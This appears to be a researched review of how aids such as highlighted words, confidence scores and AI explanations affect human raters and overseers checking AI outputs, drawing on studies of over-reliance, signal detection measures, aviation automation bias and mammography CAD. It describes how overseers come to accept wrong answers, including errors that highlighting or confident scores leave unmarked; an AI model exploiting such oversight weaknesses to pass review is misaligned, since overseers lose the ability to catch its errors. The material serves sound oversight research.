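# Visual and Statistical Aids for Human Judgement of AI Outputs: Evidence on Accuracy and Over-reliance

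## What are these aids, and what should they do for an overseer?

Many people now check the output of AI systems for a living, often with software that adds something to the output, such as coloured words, a confidence score, a quoted source or a critique written by a second AI system. These additions are called aids, and the person who judges whether an output is correct, safe or acceptable is called an overseer. An overseer whose judgements a company collects as data is usually called a rater. For example, a rater might have two minutes to judge a 500-word answer about a drug's side effects, in which the software has shaded eleven words red. Reading the whole answer at an ordinary speed of about 250 words a minute would take the full two minutes and leave no time to look anything up. Going straight to the red words would leave time for a search or two, but whether that is a good idea depends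 on what the shading means and whether it covers the answer's mistakes.

### Who does the checking

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, lists three uses for human judgements of AI outputs: training, evaluation and monitoring. In training, developers adjust a model towards the answers that raters prefer, so a rater who approves a fluent falsehood makes the model more likely to produce others. In evaluation, raters label a sample of outputs to estimate the model's error rate. Monitoring goes on after release. When the system is an agent, which carries out a task over many steps, the overseer reviews actions as well as text. A programmer may have to approve a command before the agent runs it, or read a log of several hundred commands afterwards.

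Users would not expect some of this work. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) described people reading real ChatGPT conversations, including sensitive details, to improve OpenAI's models. Outside the AI companies, the overseer is often an expert in the subject. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce the risk of harm. One of their examples is a hospital tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects the report on one patient, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a safety officer watches for drift, a change in the system's performance over time. These roles need different aids, since the radiologist needs help with a single image and the safety officer needs a chart that covers thousands.

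Time is short for nearly all of them. One rater of Google's Gemini models told *The Guardian* that her time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, according to the story as reproduced in the blog post *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Raters of Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, sometimes had three minutes, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. In a survey by the CWA, an American trade union, more than half of the data workers who get an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately.

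Experts can also struggle to check every AI output in the time available. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, which left less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every grade, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had a sample solution and the AI system's marks, but nothing to show them where to look first.

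### What an aid can show

Aids differ mainly in how much of the judging they have already done by the time the overseer sees them.

| Aid | What the overseer sees | What the overseer must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Text statistics | Words coloured by their probability under a language model | Whether an unexpected word is also a wrong one |
| Confidence | A percentage, a bar or a colour for a whole answer | Whether this answer is one of the misses |
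| Evidence | Search results, or quotations from sources | Whether the source is sound and supports the claim |
| Explanation | Reasons for an answer, often step by step | Whether the reasons are true and lead to the answer |
| Critique | A list of alleged faults | Whether each fault is real, and what the list omits |
| Verdict | A label such as "accurate" or "inaccurate" | Whether to believe it |
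| Summary of many outputs | Counts, charts or clusters | Which outputs to open and read |

Real tools usually combine several of these. The hospital tool highlights suspect regions of the scan and prints a probability of bleeding. The fact-checker that Jain and colleagues built splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, picks out quotations, reasons about them, and rates each claim and then the sentence. Each step produces its own text, so the researchers could show raters some pieces and hide others. An evidence-only aid shows just the sources or quotations, with no reasoning, verdict or confidence score. The system still decides which quotations to show, so this kind of aid is less neutral than it looks, and a rater who reads only those quotations will not see a source that the search missed.

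### From a probability to a red word

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it uses the text so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is", a model assigns 0.90 to "Canberra", 0.06 to "Sydney", 0.02 to "Melbourne", 0.02 to "Perth" and almost zero to everything else. If the answer under review says "Sydney", software can extract three numbers from that position.

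Token probability is the plainest: 0.06. Rank is the token's place when all candidates stand in order of probability, so "Sydney" has rank 2. Entropy describes the position and ignores which token the writer chose. It measures how widely the model spreads its probability:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The sum runs over all candidate tokens. For the four cities it is about 0.6 bits, which is low because one name has nearly all the probability. Four candidates at 0.25 each would give 2 bits. The three numbers can conflict. When a sentence could continue in a hundred ways, the most likely next token may rank first with a probability of only 0.06.

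The designer then has to decide how to turn probabilities into colours, and a rater who sees a red word can't see which choices were made. A rule that shades every token below 0.05 leaves "Sydney" plain, while a rule that shades every token below 0.10 turns it red. If a long name consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95, the designer can use the lowest, 0.2, or multiply them to get 0.17. Multiplying makes long words look more suspicious than short ones. The designer also has to choose whether the probabilities come from the system that wrote the text or from a different model that reads it afterwards, and the two will give different probabilities for some words.

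Red marks an unexpected word, which may still be correct. "She spent the summer in Tromsø" may be true, but "Tromsø" will have a tiny probability because so many other places could have stood there. Rare surnames, exact figures and unusual synonyms tend to come out red for the same reason. False statements can also go unmarked, which is worse for a fact-checker. People have written so often that the Great Wall of China is visible from space that a model may give every word of that sentence a high probability, so none of it would be red. The highlighting caught the error in the Australian example only because the model already had the right answer and the text departed from it.

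### Where confidence scores come from

A confidence score applies to a whole answer or verdict, and one way to get it is to run the system many times. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and threw away the runs whose output had the wrong format. The most common rating among the remaining runs became the verdict, and the share of those runs that agreed with it became the confidence. If 48 runs remain and 36 of them rate the sentence inaccurate, the verdict is "inaccurate" at 75%. This score measures consistency, so a system that makes the same mistake in all 50 runs scores 100%.

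The easier way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how sure it is. Its reply, such as "90%", is just more generated text, and nothing in the procedure ensures that it matches how often the model is right.

Either kind of score should be calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the system is right. Suppose a fact-checker gives 100 verdicts at 90% confidence and another 100 at 60%. If 90 of the first hundred and 60 of the second are right, it is perfectly calibrated. If 72 and 58 are right, the 60% score is roughly accurate but the 90% score is badly overconfident, because a rater who takes it at face value expects 10 mistakes and gets 28. Calibration isn't enough on its own. A system that is right 75% of the time and prints "75%" beside every verdict is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the rater decide which verdicts to check.

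The DeepMind fact-checker did better than that. Its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time over 1,918 sentences, but only 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. That implies about 92% accuracy on the rest, so the score separated risky verdicts from safer ones, at least for this system on this kind of sentence. The display can hide some of this information. For example, a traffic light that turns green at 80% makes verdicts at 81% and 99% look the same, but verdicts at 79% and 81% look different.

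### Ways of going wrong with an aid

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking for oneself. In one form, a rater acts on wrong advice, for instance by rejecting a correct date because it is marked in red. In the other, the rater misses an error that the system did not flag, such as a tenfold overdose.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply them in a way that lets overseers remain aware of a possible tendency to rely automatically on the output, which the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly and override it. These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated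 products that Annex I covers. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The delay was partly due to late technical standards; the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with later updates, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Awareness is a modest requirement in any case. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal paper, argues that the law's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias, and a warning seems unlikely to help a rater who has only two minutes.

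Over-reliance means doing worse with an aid than without it on the cases where the aid is wrong. For example, a rater is over-relying if they catch seven of ten false sentences alone, but only four of the same ten when an aid has marked them all "accurate". Over-reliance is narrower than automation bias and easier to count. A rater who follows every cue blindly, but would have made the same mistakes alone, shows automation bias without over-reliance in this sense. Under-reliance means failing to use the aid where it is right, as when the aid quotes a source that plainly contradicts a sentence and the rater passes the sentence anyway.

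Complementarity is a stricter standard because the human and AI together must be more accurate than the better of the two alone. If a rater is right 75% of the time and the AI system 85%, a joint score of 90% is complementarity. A joint score of 80% improves on the rater's accuracy, but the AI system alone would have produced better labels. Gaube and colleagues put this kind of synergy at the top of a scale of difficulty, above detecting errors and taking over when the system fails. An aid that reaches only the lower levels may still be worth having, particularly where the law requires a person in the loop regardless of accuracy.

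### Two expectations

Aids are meant to help an overseer who cannot check everything decide what to check. A signal that is even roughly right about where the errors are should work better than choosing blindly. Such a signal could have helped the participants who had 15 seconds per test answer.

The argument against these aids is that an overseer under pressure may accept a cue instead of checking the output, because checking takes time and accepting a cue takes none. Jain and colleagues, summing up earlier research, describe over-reliance as often a rational trade-off, which would explain why intelligent and conscientious people do it too. Some raters go further and have AI do the work itself. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several of the thousands of contractors who help to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for doing this.

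Whether shading helps a rater can depend on how many of the mistakes it covers. In an invented example, a batch of answers contains ten mistakes, and a hurried rater without an aid finds five. If red shading covers eight of the ten, a rater who checks only the red words, and judges them well, finds eight. If it covers three, the same rater finds only three, fewer than without the aid. Both expectations predict that raters will find more of the shaded mistakes. They differ on the unshaded ones, which raters should find about as often as before if the aid only directs attention, but less often if it has replaced their reading.

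## How do we know whether an aid improved judgement or only raised agreement?

An aid can raise a rater's accuracy without giving any information about which answers are correct. Suppose that 90 of 100 answers are correct, and that a rater working alone accepts 72 of those 90 and catches 7 of the 10 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 79%. A green tick is then added to every answer, right or wrong. The rater becomes more trusting, accepts 81 of the correct answers and catches only 5 of the errors, which raises accuracy to 86%. A rater who accepted every answer without reading it would score 90%.

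In real experiments too, an aid can raise accuracy simply by making people agree with the AI more often. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) re-analysed a study by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. One group saw an AI system's prediction, and another saw the prediction plus a heatmap that highlighted words at random. The group with the random heatmap ranked higher on both accepting the AI's predictions and accuracy. The AI was consistently better than the participants at this task, so agreeing with it more often was enough to raise their accuracy.

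Reporting accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong shows whether an aid improved judgement or only raised agreement. With the green tick, accuracy rises from 80% to 90% on the correct answers and falls from 70% to 50% on the wrong ones. If the aid gives a verdict on someone else's text, as a fact-checker does, the split depends on whether the verdict is right rather than whether the text is accurate.

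*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why responses to right and wrong advice should be measured separately. Adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance, meaning following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

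### Sensitivity and response bias

When a rater's accuracy rises on correct answers and falls on incorrect ones, the rater may have become more willing to accept answers, worse at telling good answers from bad, or both. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, measures these two changes separately. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task.

The theory assumes that each answer leaves the rater with an impression of how sound it is. Correct answers make a better impression on average, but the impressions overlap, and the rater accepts every answer above some cut-off. Let H be the share of correct answers that the rater accepts, and F the share of incorrect answers that the rater accepts. If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, then:

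d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and is zero for a rater who accepts wrong answers as often as right ones. Response bias, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A rater leans towards accepting answers if c is negative and towards rejecting them if it is positive.

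Without the tick, the rater in the green tick example has H = 0.80 and F = 0.30, so d′ is 1.37 and c is −0.16. With the tick, H = 0.90 and F = 0.50, so d′ is 1.28 and c is −0.64. Sensitivity fell slightly, so the seven-point gain in accuracy came entirely from the rater's shift towards accepting.

Aids can also push a judge the other way. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had language models, in place of human overseers, check restaurant recommendations that came with increasingly detailed accounts of how the recommending system had verified them. The overseers caught at least 99% of the planted errors throughout. But the most susceptible one went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. (Chen and colleagues treat rejection as the positive response, so in their paper a negative c means a leaning towards rejecting.)

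Even with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a single accuracy figure can hide a difference in how readily people accept answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, found the same accuracy, 60.4%, for people who saw a model's reasoning and for people who saw arguments for and against its answer. The first group accepted 75.0% of the correct answers and 54.0% of the incorrect ones; the second accepted 67.7% and 46.9%. The first group accepted answers more readily, but the two were about equally good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones (d′ of about 0.57 and 0.54, a negligible difference for groups of 25 people judging eight answers each).

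### A worked example: Highlighted Chain of Thought

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested highlighting that links an answer to its question. A prompt makes the language model repeat the question with tags around the key facts, then write a step-by-step answer with tags around the same facts. Software turns the tags into colours, so a reader can trace a number in the answer back to the question. The colours do not represent token probability.

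The researchers took 30 correct and 30 incorrect answers from each of two datasets, one of arithmetic problems and one of questions about a passage of text. They then made a plain version of each answer by removing only the tags. Each of 63 students judged ten answers, either all highlighted or all plain, with at most two minutes per answer and no scratch paper or outside sources.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
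|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on correct answers (H) | 84.48% | 78.82% |
| Accuracy on incorrect answers | 54.83% | 72.21% |
| Incorrect answers accepted (F) | 45.17% | 27.79% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.45 | −0.11 |
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |

With highlights, z(H) is 1.014 and z(F) is −0.121, so d′ is about 1.14. Without them, the values are 0.800 and −0.589, so d′ is about 1.39. The students with highlights were faster, somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and much more inclined to accept answers.

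One of the wrong answers that students accepted suggests how this happens. The question was how many field goals a kicker had made in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The passage mentioned three, from 46, 19 and 37 yards, but the model did not highlight the 37-yard kick and answered two. A student who checked the answer against the highlighted facts would have found a match.

The d′ and c values are illustrative, because they come from averages over students who differed widely (standard deviations of 20 to 30 percentage points), and calculating d′ from averages is not the same as averaging each student's d′. Nguyen and colleagues also counted any answer that took over two minutes as a rejection. The group without highlights was slower and may have run out of time more often, which would make it look more sceptical than it was.

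### When would the highlights pay off?

Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, and on that mixture the highlights lowered average accuracy from about 75.5% to 69.7%. For other mixtures, let p be the share of correct answers. Average accuracy is then p times the accuracy on correct answers plus (1 − p) times the accuracy on incorrect ones. Highlights gain 5.66 points on the correct answers and lose 17.38 on the incorrect ones, so they break even when:

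5.66p = 17.38(1 − p)

This gives p ≈ 0.75. Highlights raise average accuracy if more than about three-quarters of the answers are correct, and lower it otherwise.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights help in practice because models are right far more often than wrong. Using the same formula, they estimate an average gain of 3.33 points across 17 datasets and five models. They estimate a loss on the SpartQA dataset, where the models were right only about 59% to 72% of the time with the highlighting prompt.

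Part of the estimated gain comes from the models rather than the readers, because the highlighting prompt also made the models more accurate and the estimate uses each version's own accuracy. On AQUA, a dataset of arithmetic problems, one model's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 96.1%, and the estimate for human checking rose by 5.8 points. If the model's accuracy had stayed at 81.4%, the estimate would have risen by about 1.4 points.

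A bigger problem is that average accuracy counts all mistakes equally. If 900 of 1,000 answers were correct, then at the experiment's rates, students with highlights would wrongly reject 140 correct answers instead of 191, but they would catch 55 of the 100 errors instead of 72. That is 51 fewer false alarms and 17 more missed errors, so despite raising average accuracy, the highlights would do more harm than good if missing an error is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. Missing a wrong drug dose seems worse than that. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of whether checking works, because accepting all 1,000 answers unread would score 90%, compared with about 82% for checking with highlights and 78% for checking without them.

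The time saved is a better argument for the highlights. If one answer in ten is wrong, there are always more answers to check, and wrong answers take as long to judge as right ones, a student with highlights gets through about 76 answers an hour and catches 4.2 errors. A student without them gets through 58 and catches the same number. Where every answer needs a reliable check, the students without highlights did better, because they caught a larger share of the errors.

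### Did the advice change anyone's mind?

A rater who accepts a wrong answer with an aid might have accepted it anyway. To find out, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask each person to answer alone, then show the AI's advice and let the person revise the answer. They set aside the cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, since nobody can tell whom the person relied on, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

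- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) would both be 100% for someone who always knew whether to trust the AI or their own judgement. Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero.

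Schemmer and colleagues tested this on 200 people, again with fake hotel reviews. One group saw only the AI's prediction, and the other also saw the words that had influenced it, highlighted in colour. RAIR was 29.59% with the prediction alone and 38.87% with the highlighting. RSR was 71.87% and 69.45% respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They conclude that the highlighting did more than make people agree with the AI, because greater agreement alone would also have lowered RSR significantly. This conclusion is plausible but not secure, because the RAIR result only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05) and a study of this size could easily miss a modest fall in RSR.

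In other experiments, the two ratios have moved in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations based on features alone, but a lower RSR than no explanation. Reporting only the RAIR would have made the examples look successful. Researchers have not settled on these measures, either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, counts them as one of three main approaches and finds little research on whether any of the three is valid across different subjects.

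### Comparison with an ideal decision-maker

Counting every wrong acceptance as over-reliance can be unfair to the rater. If an AI system is right 90% of the time, the rater alone is right less often, and nothing on the screen helps the rater tell which answers are wrong, then the rater does best by accepting every answer. The rater will then accept all of the AI's mistakes, including some they would have caught alone.

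Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and picks the answer with the better expected payoff. The comparison uses four scores. In an invented example, always following either the person or the AI, whichever is better overall, scores 75 points, the baseline. The ideal decision-maker scores 85, the benchmark, and the participants score 77. The fourth score, 84, is the highest possible for someone who, when the two answers differ, follows the AI exactly as often as the participants did.

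The benchmark is ten points above the baseline. Participants lost one of those points by following the AI too often or too rarely (Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss), and another seven by following it on the wrong cases (discrimination loss). The distinction is similar to the one between response bias and sensitivity, but it measures mistakes by how many points they lose.

Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice and, in some groups, explanations. They suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that participants did follow the AI more than an ideal decision-maker would, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the gap between participants and the ideal came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would have achieved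 little. The exact benchmark is uncertain because almost every question is unique and the calculation can count luck as knowledge, but a more cautious version supported the same conclusions.

The same method can show that an experiment had little chance of finding complementarity. In Lai and Tan's study, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would gain only slightly from having the participants' answers.

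### Opportunity and risk

If somebody will later combine human and AI judgements, what matters is how often the human is right when the AI is wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the share of all cases where this happens the opportunity. The risk is the share where the AI is right and the human is wrong. In this invented example, an aid is introduced for 1,000 cases, and the AI's own answers stay the same:

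| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 550 | 630 |
| Only the human right (opportunity) | 100 | 50 |
| Only the AI right (risk) | 150 | 70 |
| Both wrong | 200 | 250 |

The AI is right 70% of the time in both columns, while human accuracy rises from 65% to 68% with the aid. Routing means choosing, case by case, whether to use the human's answer or the AI's. A perfect router scores 80% before the aid but only 75% after it. Its gain over the human or AI alone, whichever is more accurate, always equals the smaller of opportunity and risk, which here falls from ten points to five. The humans became more accurate by answering more like the AI, a pattern Shi and colleagues also found with the aids they tested.

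The AI's answers have to stay fixed for this comparison. If the AI changes along with the aid, as it did in the estimates for Highlighted Chain of Thought, a change in opportunity may come from the AI instead of the humans.

### Faults in the design of experiments

Some studies give every group the AI's advice and vary only the explanation. Without an unaided comparison, they can't show whether the advice itself reduced accuracy. Schemmer and colleagues could check this because they had everyone's answers from before the advice. In the group without explanations, accuracy went from 55.50% before the advice to 53.94% after it.

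Comparing aided raters with an unaided group can mislead if the groups' data differ in other ways. Shi and colleagues took a vote among the raters of each question. On one dataset, older data had given the unaided group about seven raters per question, compared with about three in the aided groups. Larger panels vote more accurately, so the aids wrongly appeared harmful. On another dataset, their software had discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because of formatting, such as "1. TRUE" instead of "1: TRUE", but only 0.08% of the answers in one aided group, which accounted for most of that aid's apparent advantage. They corrected both faults, but they cannot confirm from their records that they assigned people to the groups at random, so they present the differences between groups as observational.

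The effects of order and practice can also be mistaken for an effect of the aid. If everyone works alone first and with the aid second, practice improves performance in the second round and fatigue worsens it. The RAIR and RSR measures also require a second answer to the same question, and some people would have corrected themselves on a second look without any advice. Researchers can randomise the order, or give a control group a second look with no aid. Committing to a first answer might also make people less willing to follow the AI. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with predictions of re-arrest and found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered first and people who saw the AI's recommendation from the start, though Guo and colleagues think this conclusion should be re-examined.

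Many of these experiments also make the AI wrong half the time. Schemmer and colleagues had a system with 86% accuracy and selected reviews on which it scored 50%. Palod and colleagues explain that they did the same because, with a nearly perfect AI, people who accept everything do well and every aid looks good. Balanced samples also provide enough wrong answers to measure how people respond to them. But people who see errors in half the answers have good reason to be suspicious, and they may become less careful when errors are rare. The 75% break-even point for highlights assumes that students would still catch the same share of errors when nine answers in ten are right, but Nguyen and colleagues tested them only with half the answers right.

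## What did decision aids in aviation and medicine do to human judgement?

Pilots and doctors used automated advice for decades before companies hired people to rate chatbot answers, and some of the earliest came from simple formulas. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book comparing two ways to make predictions about a person from facts such as test scores and a case history. In the clinical method an expert thinks the facts over, while in the statistical method a formula combines them using weights calculated from past cases. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the expert.

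Many more studies followed, with nearly the same result. Meehl put the number at 136 in a later preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. The formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the clinician in only 6% to 16%. The rest were roughly ties, which still favour the formula because it costs almost nothing to run.

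### Why people do worse than the formula in front of them

One reason formulas can be more accurate than experts is that they are consistent. A formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time, while a tired or distracted expert may not. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) fitted a simple formula to the judgements of each of 29 clinicians, who had used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The formula was usually more accurate than the clinician it was based on, because it applied that clinician's rules consistently.

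That doesn't explain why an expert who can see the formula's answer would still do worse than the formula. In Meehl's best-known example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but a clinician who knows the man has just broken his leg rightly overrules it. Meehl argued that mental health professionals rarely have such clear information and so should rarely overrule a valid formula, according to the encyclopedia article *Paul E. Meehl*.

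A made-up example shows how strict this condition is. Suppose a formula answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a doctor overrules it on 20 of them. If the doctor has no skill at choosing which ones to overrule, about 16 of the overrules will spoil correct answers and four will fix mistakes, which lowers the score to about 68. The doctor beats the formula's score only if more than half of the overrules fix mistakes, but only one answer in five is a mistake. If the formula is right 95% of the time, only one answer in twenty is.

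How often people overrule an algorithm depends on what they have seen it do. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business school applicants would do as students, and let them stake a bonus on either a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had just seen it beat the human.

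Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. Participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. Participants moved about 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and about 30% when they thought it came from other people.

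The two findings are compatible. Participants in the weight-guessing experiment never saw the algorithm fail, and people can prefer an algorithm's advice to other people's while still giving it less weight than it deserves. Moving 45% of the way still leaves more weight on one's own guess. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than members of the public did, and were less accurate as a result. According to an essay in the medical journal JAMA, reported in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), roughly 75% of studies on the topic find algorithm aversion, with the strongest effects among highly trained experts. An expert overseer who keeps seeing an AI system's mistakes may therefore start to ignore its good advice.

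### Automation bias in the cockpit

Aviation psychologists worried that people trusted automation too much. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, put 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator and made the automation fail in two ways. In one, it failed to carry out an instruction, such as a change of altitude. The instruments showed the problem but no alert appeared, and the pilots missed about 55% of these failures. Psychologists call such a miss an error of omission, which is a form of automation bias.

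The pilots also faced a false engine-fire message while the other engine indicators looked normal. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down, which is an error of commission (acting on wrong advice). The pilots had said in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not justify a shutdown. Most later remembered seeing other signs of fire, though there had been none.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) gave an aid to only half of its 80 students, because a simulator study in which every pilot has automation can't show how many errors the automation caused. The students had to keep a simulated aircraft on course while watching a set of gauges, and the aid alerted its users when a gauge needed a response. The students knew that the gauges were always right. The aid missed six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

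Students without the aid responded correctly 97% of the time to the six events that the aid missed, compared with 59% for students who had it. This is over-reliance in the strict sense. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time, although they could have caught the errors by glancing at the gauges. Students without the aid rarely erred, so the task was not hard, and those with it were mostly failing to look or to act on what they saw.

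Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed this research and explained its findings by how operators divide their attention. An operator with several tasks can't watch everything, so it makes sense to give less attention to automation that usually works. This usually causes no problems, so the operator learns that checking is unnecessary, checks even less, and isn't looking when the automation fails.

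The large effect of workload supports this account. In laboratory versions of these tasks, people who only had to monitor the automation were good at catching its failures, but those who also had to steer and manage fuel by hand missed many of them. Experts were vulnerable too, and neither practice nor simple instructions got rid of the problem.

People can also look at information without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey describe experiments in which some people followed wrong advice even though they had called up all the information they needed to reject it. Requiring AI raters to open a source before they accept an answer may therefore not make them more careful, because the software can record that a rater opened the page but not whether the rater thought about it.

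### The first computer marks on mammograms

Screening mammography is the closest medical parallel to highlighted text. Radiologists look at large numbers of X-ray images, nearly all of them normal, and computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks the places that look suspicious. American regulators approved the first CAD system in 1998, and within about ten years most American screening centres were using the technology. The radiologist first read the images without the marks, then switched them on and looked again at the marked places before deciding whether to recall the woman for more tests. Radiologists were not supposed to drop a suspicion just because the software had not marked it.

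*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 American centres, seven of which adopted CAD during the study. At those seven centres, radiologists found 80.4% of cancers before CAD and 84.0% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (Medical papers call this share "sensitivity", which is different from the sensitivity that d′ measures.) The share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by nearly 20%.

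Before CAD, the radiologists recalled 80.4% of the women with cancer and 9.8% of those without. Afterwards they recalled 84.0% and 12.8%. I used these figures for a rough signal detection calculation, with a recall as the positive response. The radiologists' ability to tell the two groups apart, measured by d′, hardly changed, going from about 2.15 to about 2.13. Their response bias, measured by c, fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which means they became more willing to recall women whether or not they had cancer. Fenton and colleagues used a fuller statistical model and concluded that overall accuracy had got worse.

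The earlier results may have reflected old software, the use of mostly film images, and radiologists' inexperience with CAD. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) examined digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, about 496,000 read with CAD and 130,000 without. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it. They correctly cleared 91.6% of healthy women with CAD and 91.4% without it. The cancer detection rate was 4.1 per 1,000 either way. CAD cost American patients and insurers over $400 million a year.

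The 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without CAD were less likely to find cancers when they used it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). That would fit errors of omission, in which radiologists look less carefully at areas the software didn't mark. But this is weak evidence of such errors, because the mammograms weren't assigned to CAD at random and the interval nearly reaches 1, which would mean no effect.

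False marks probably caused much of the trouble. If the software puts two marks on an average examination and about four women in every 1,000 have a detectable cancer, a radiologist sees roughly 500 marks for each cancer. The radiologist then either learns to ignore the marks, which makes them useless, or takes a few more of them seriously, which leads to unnecessary recalls.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

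Better software has fewer errors, but radiologists still have to catch those that remain. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to put 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion with help from what they believed was a new AI product. In fact the researchers had written its suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the results:

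| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The large drop in accuracy doesn't measure over-reliance alone. It combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, because nobody read the same images without advice. It is also weak evidence of how often this happens in a clinic, where wrong suggestions are rarer than 12 in 40 and a mistake has consequences for a patient. More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones misread more than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions.

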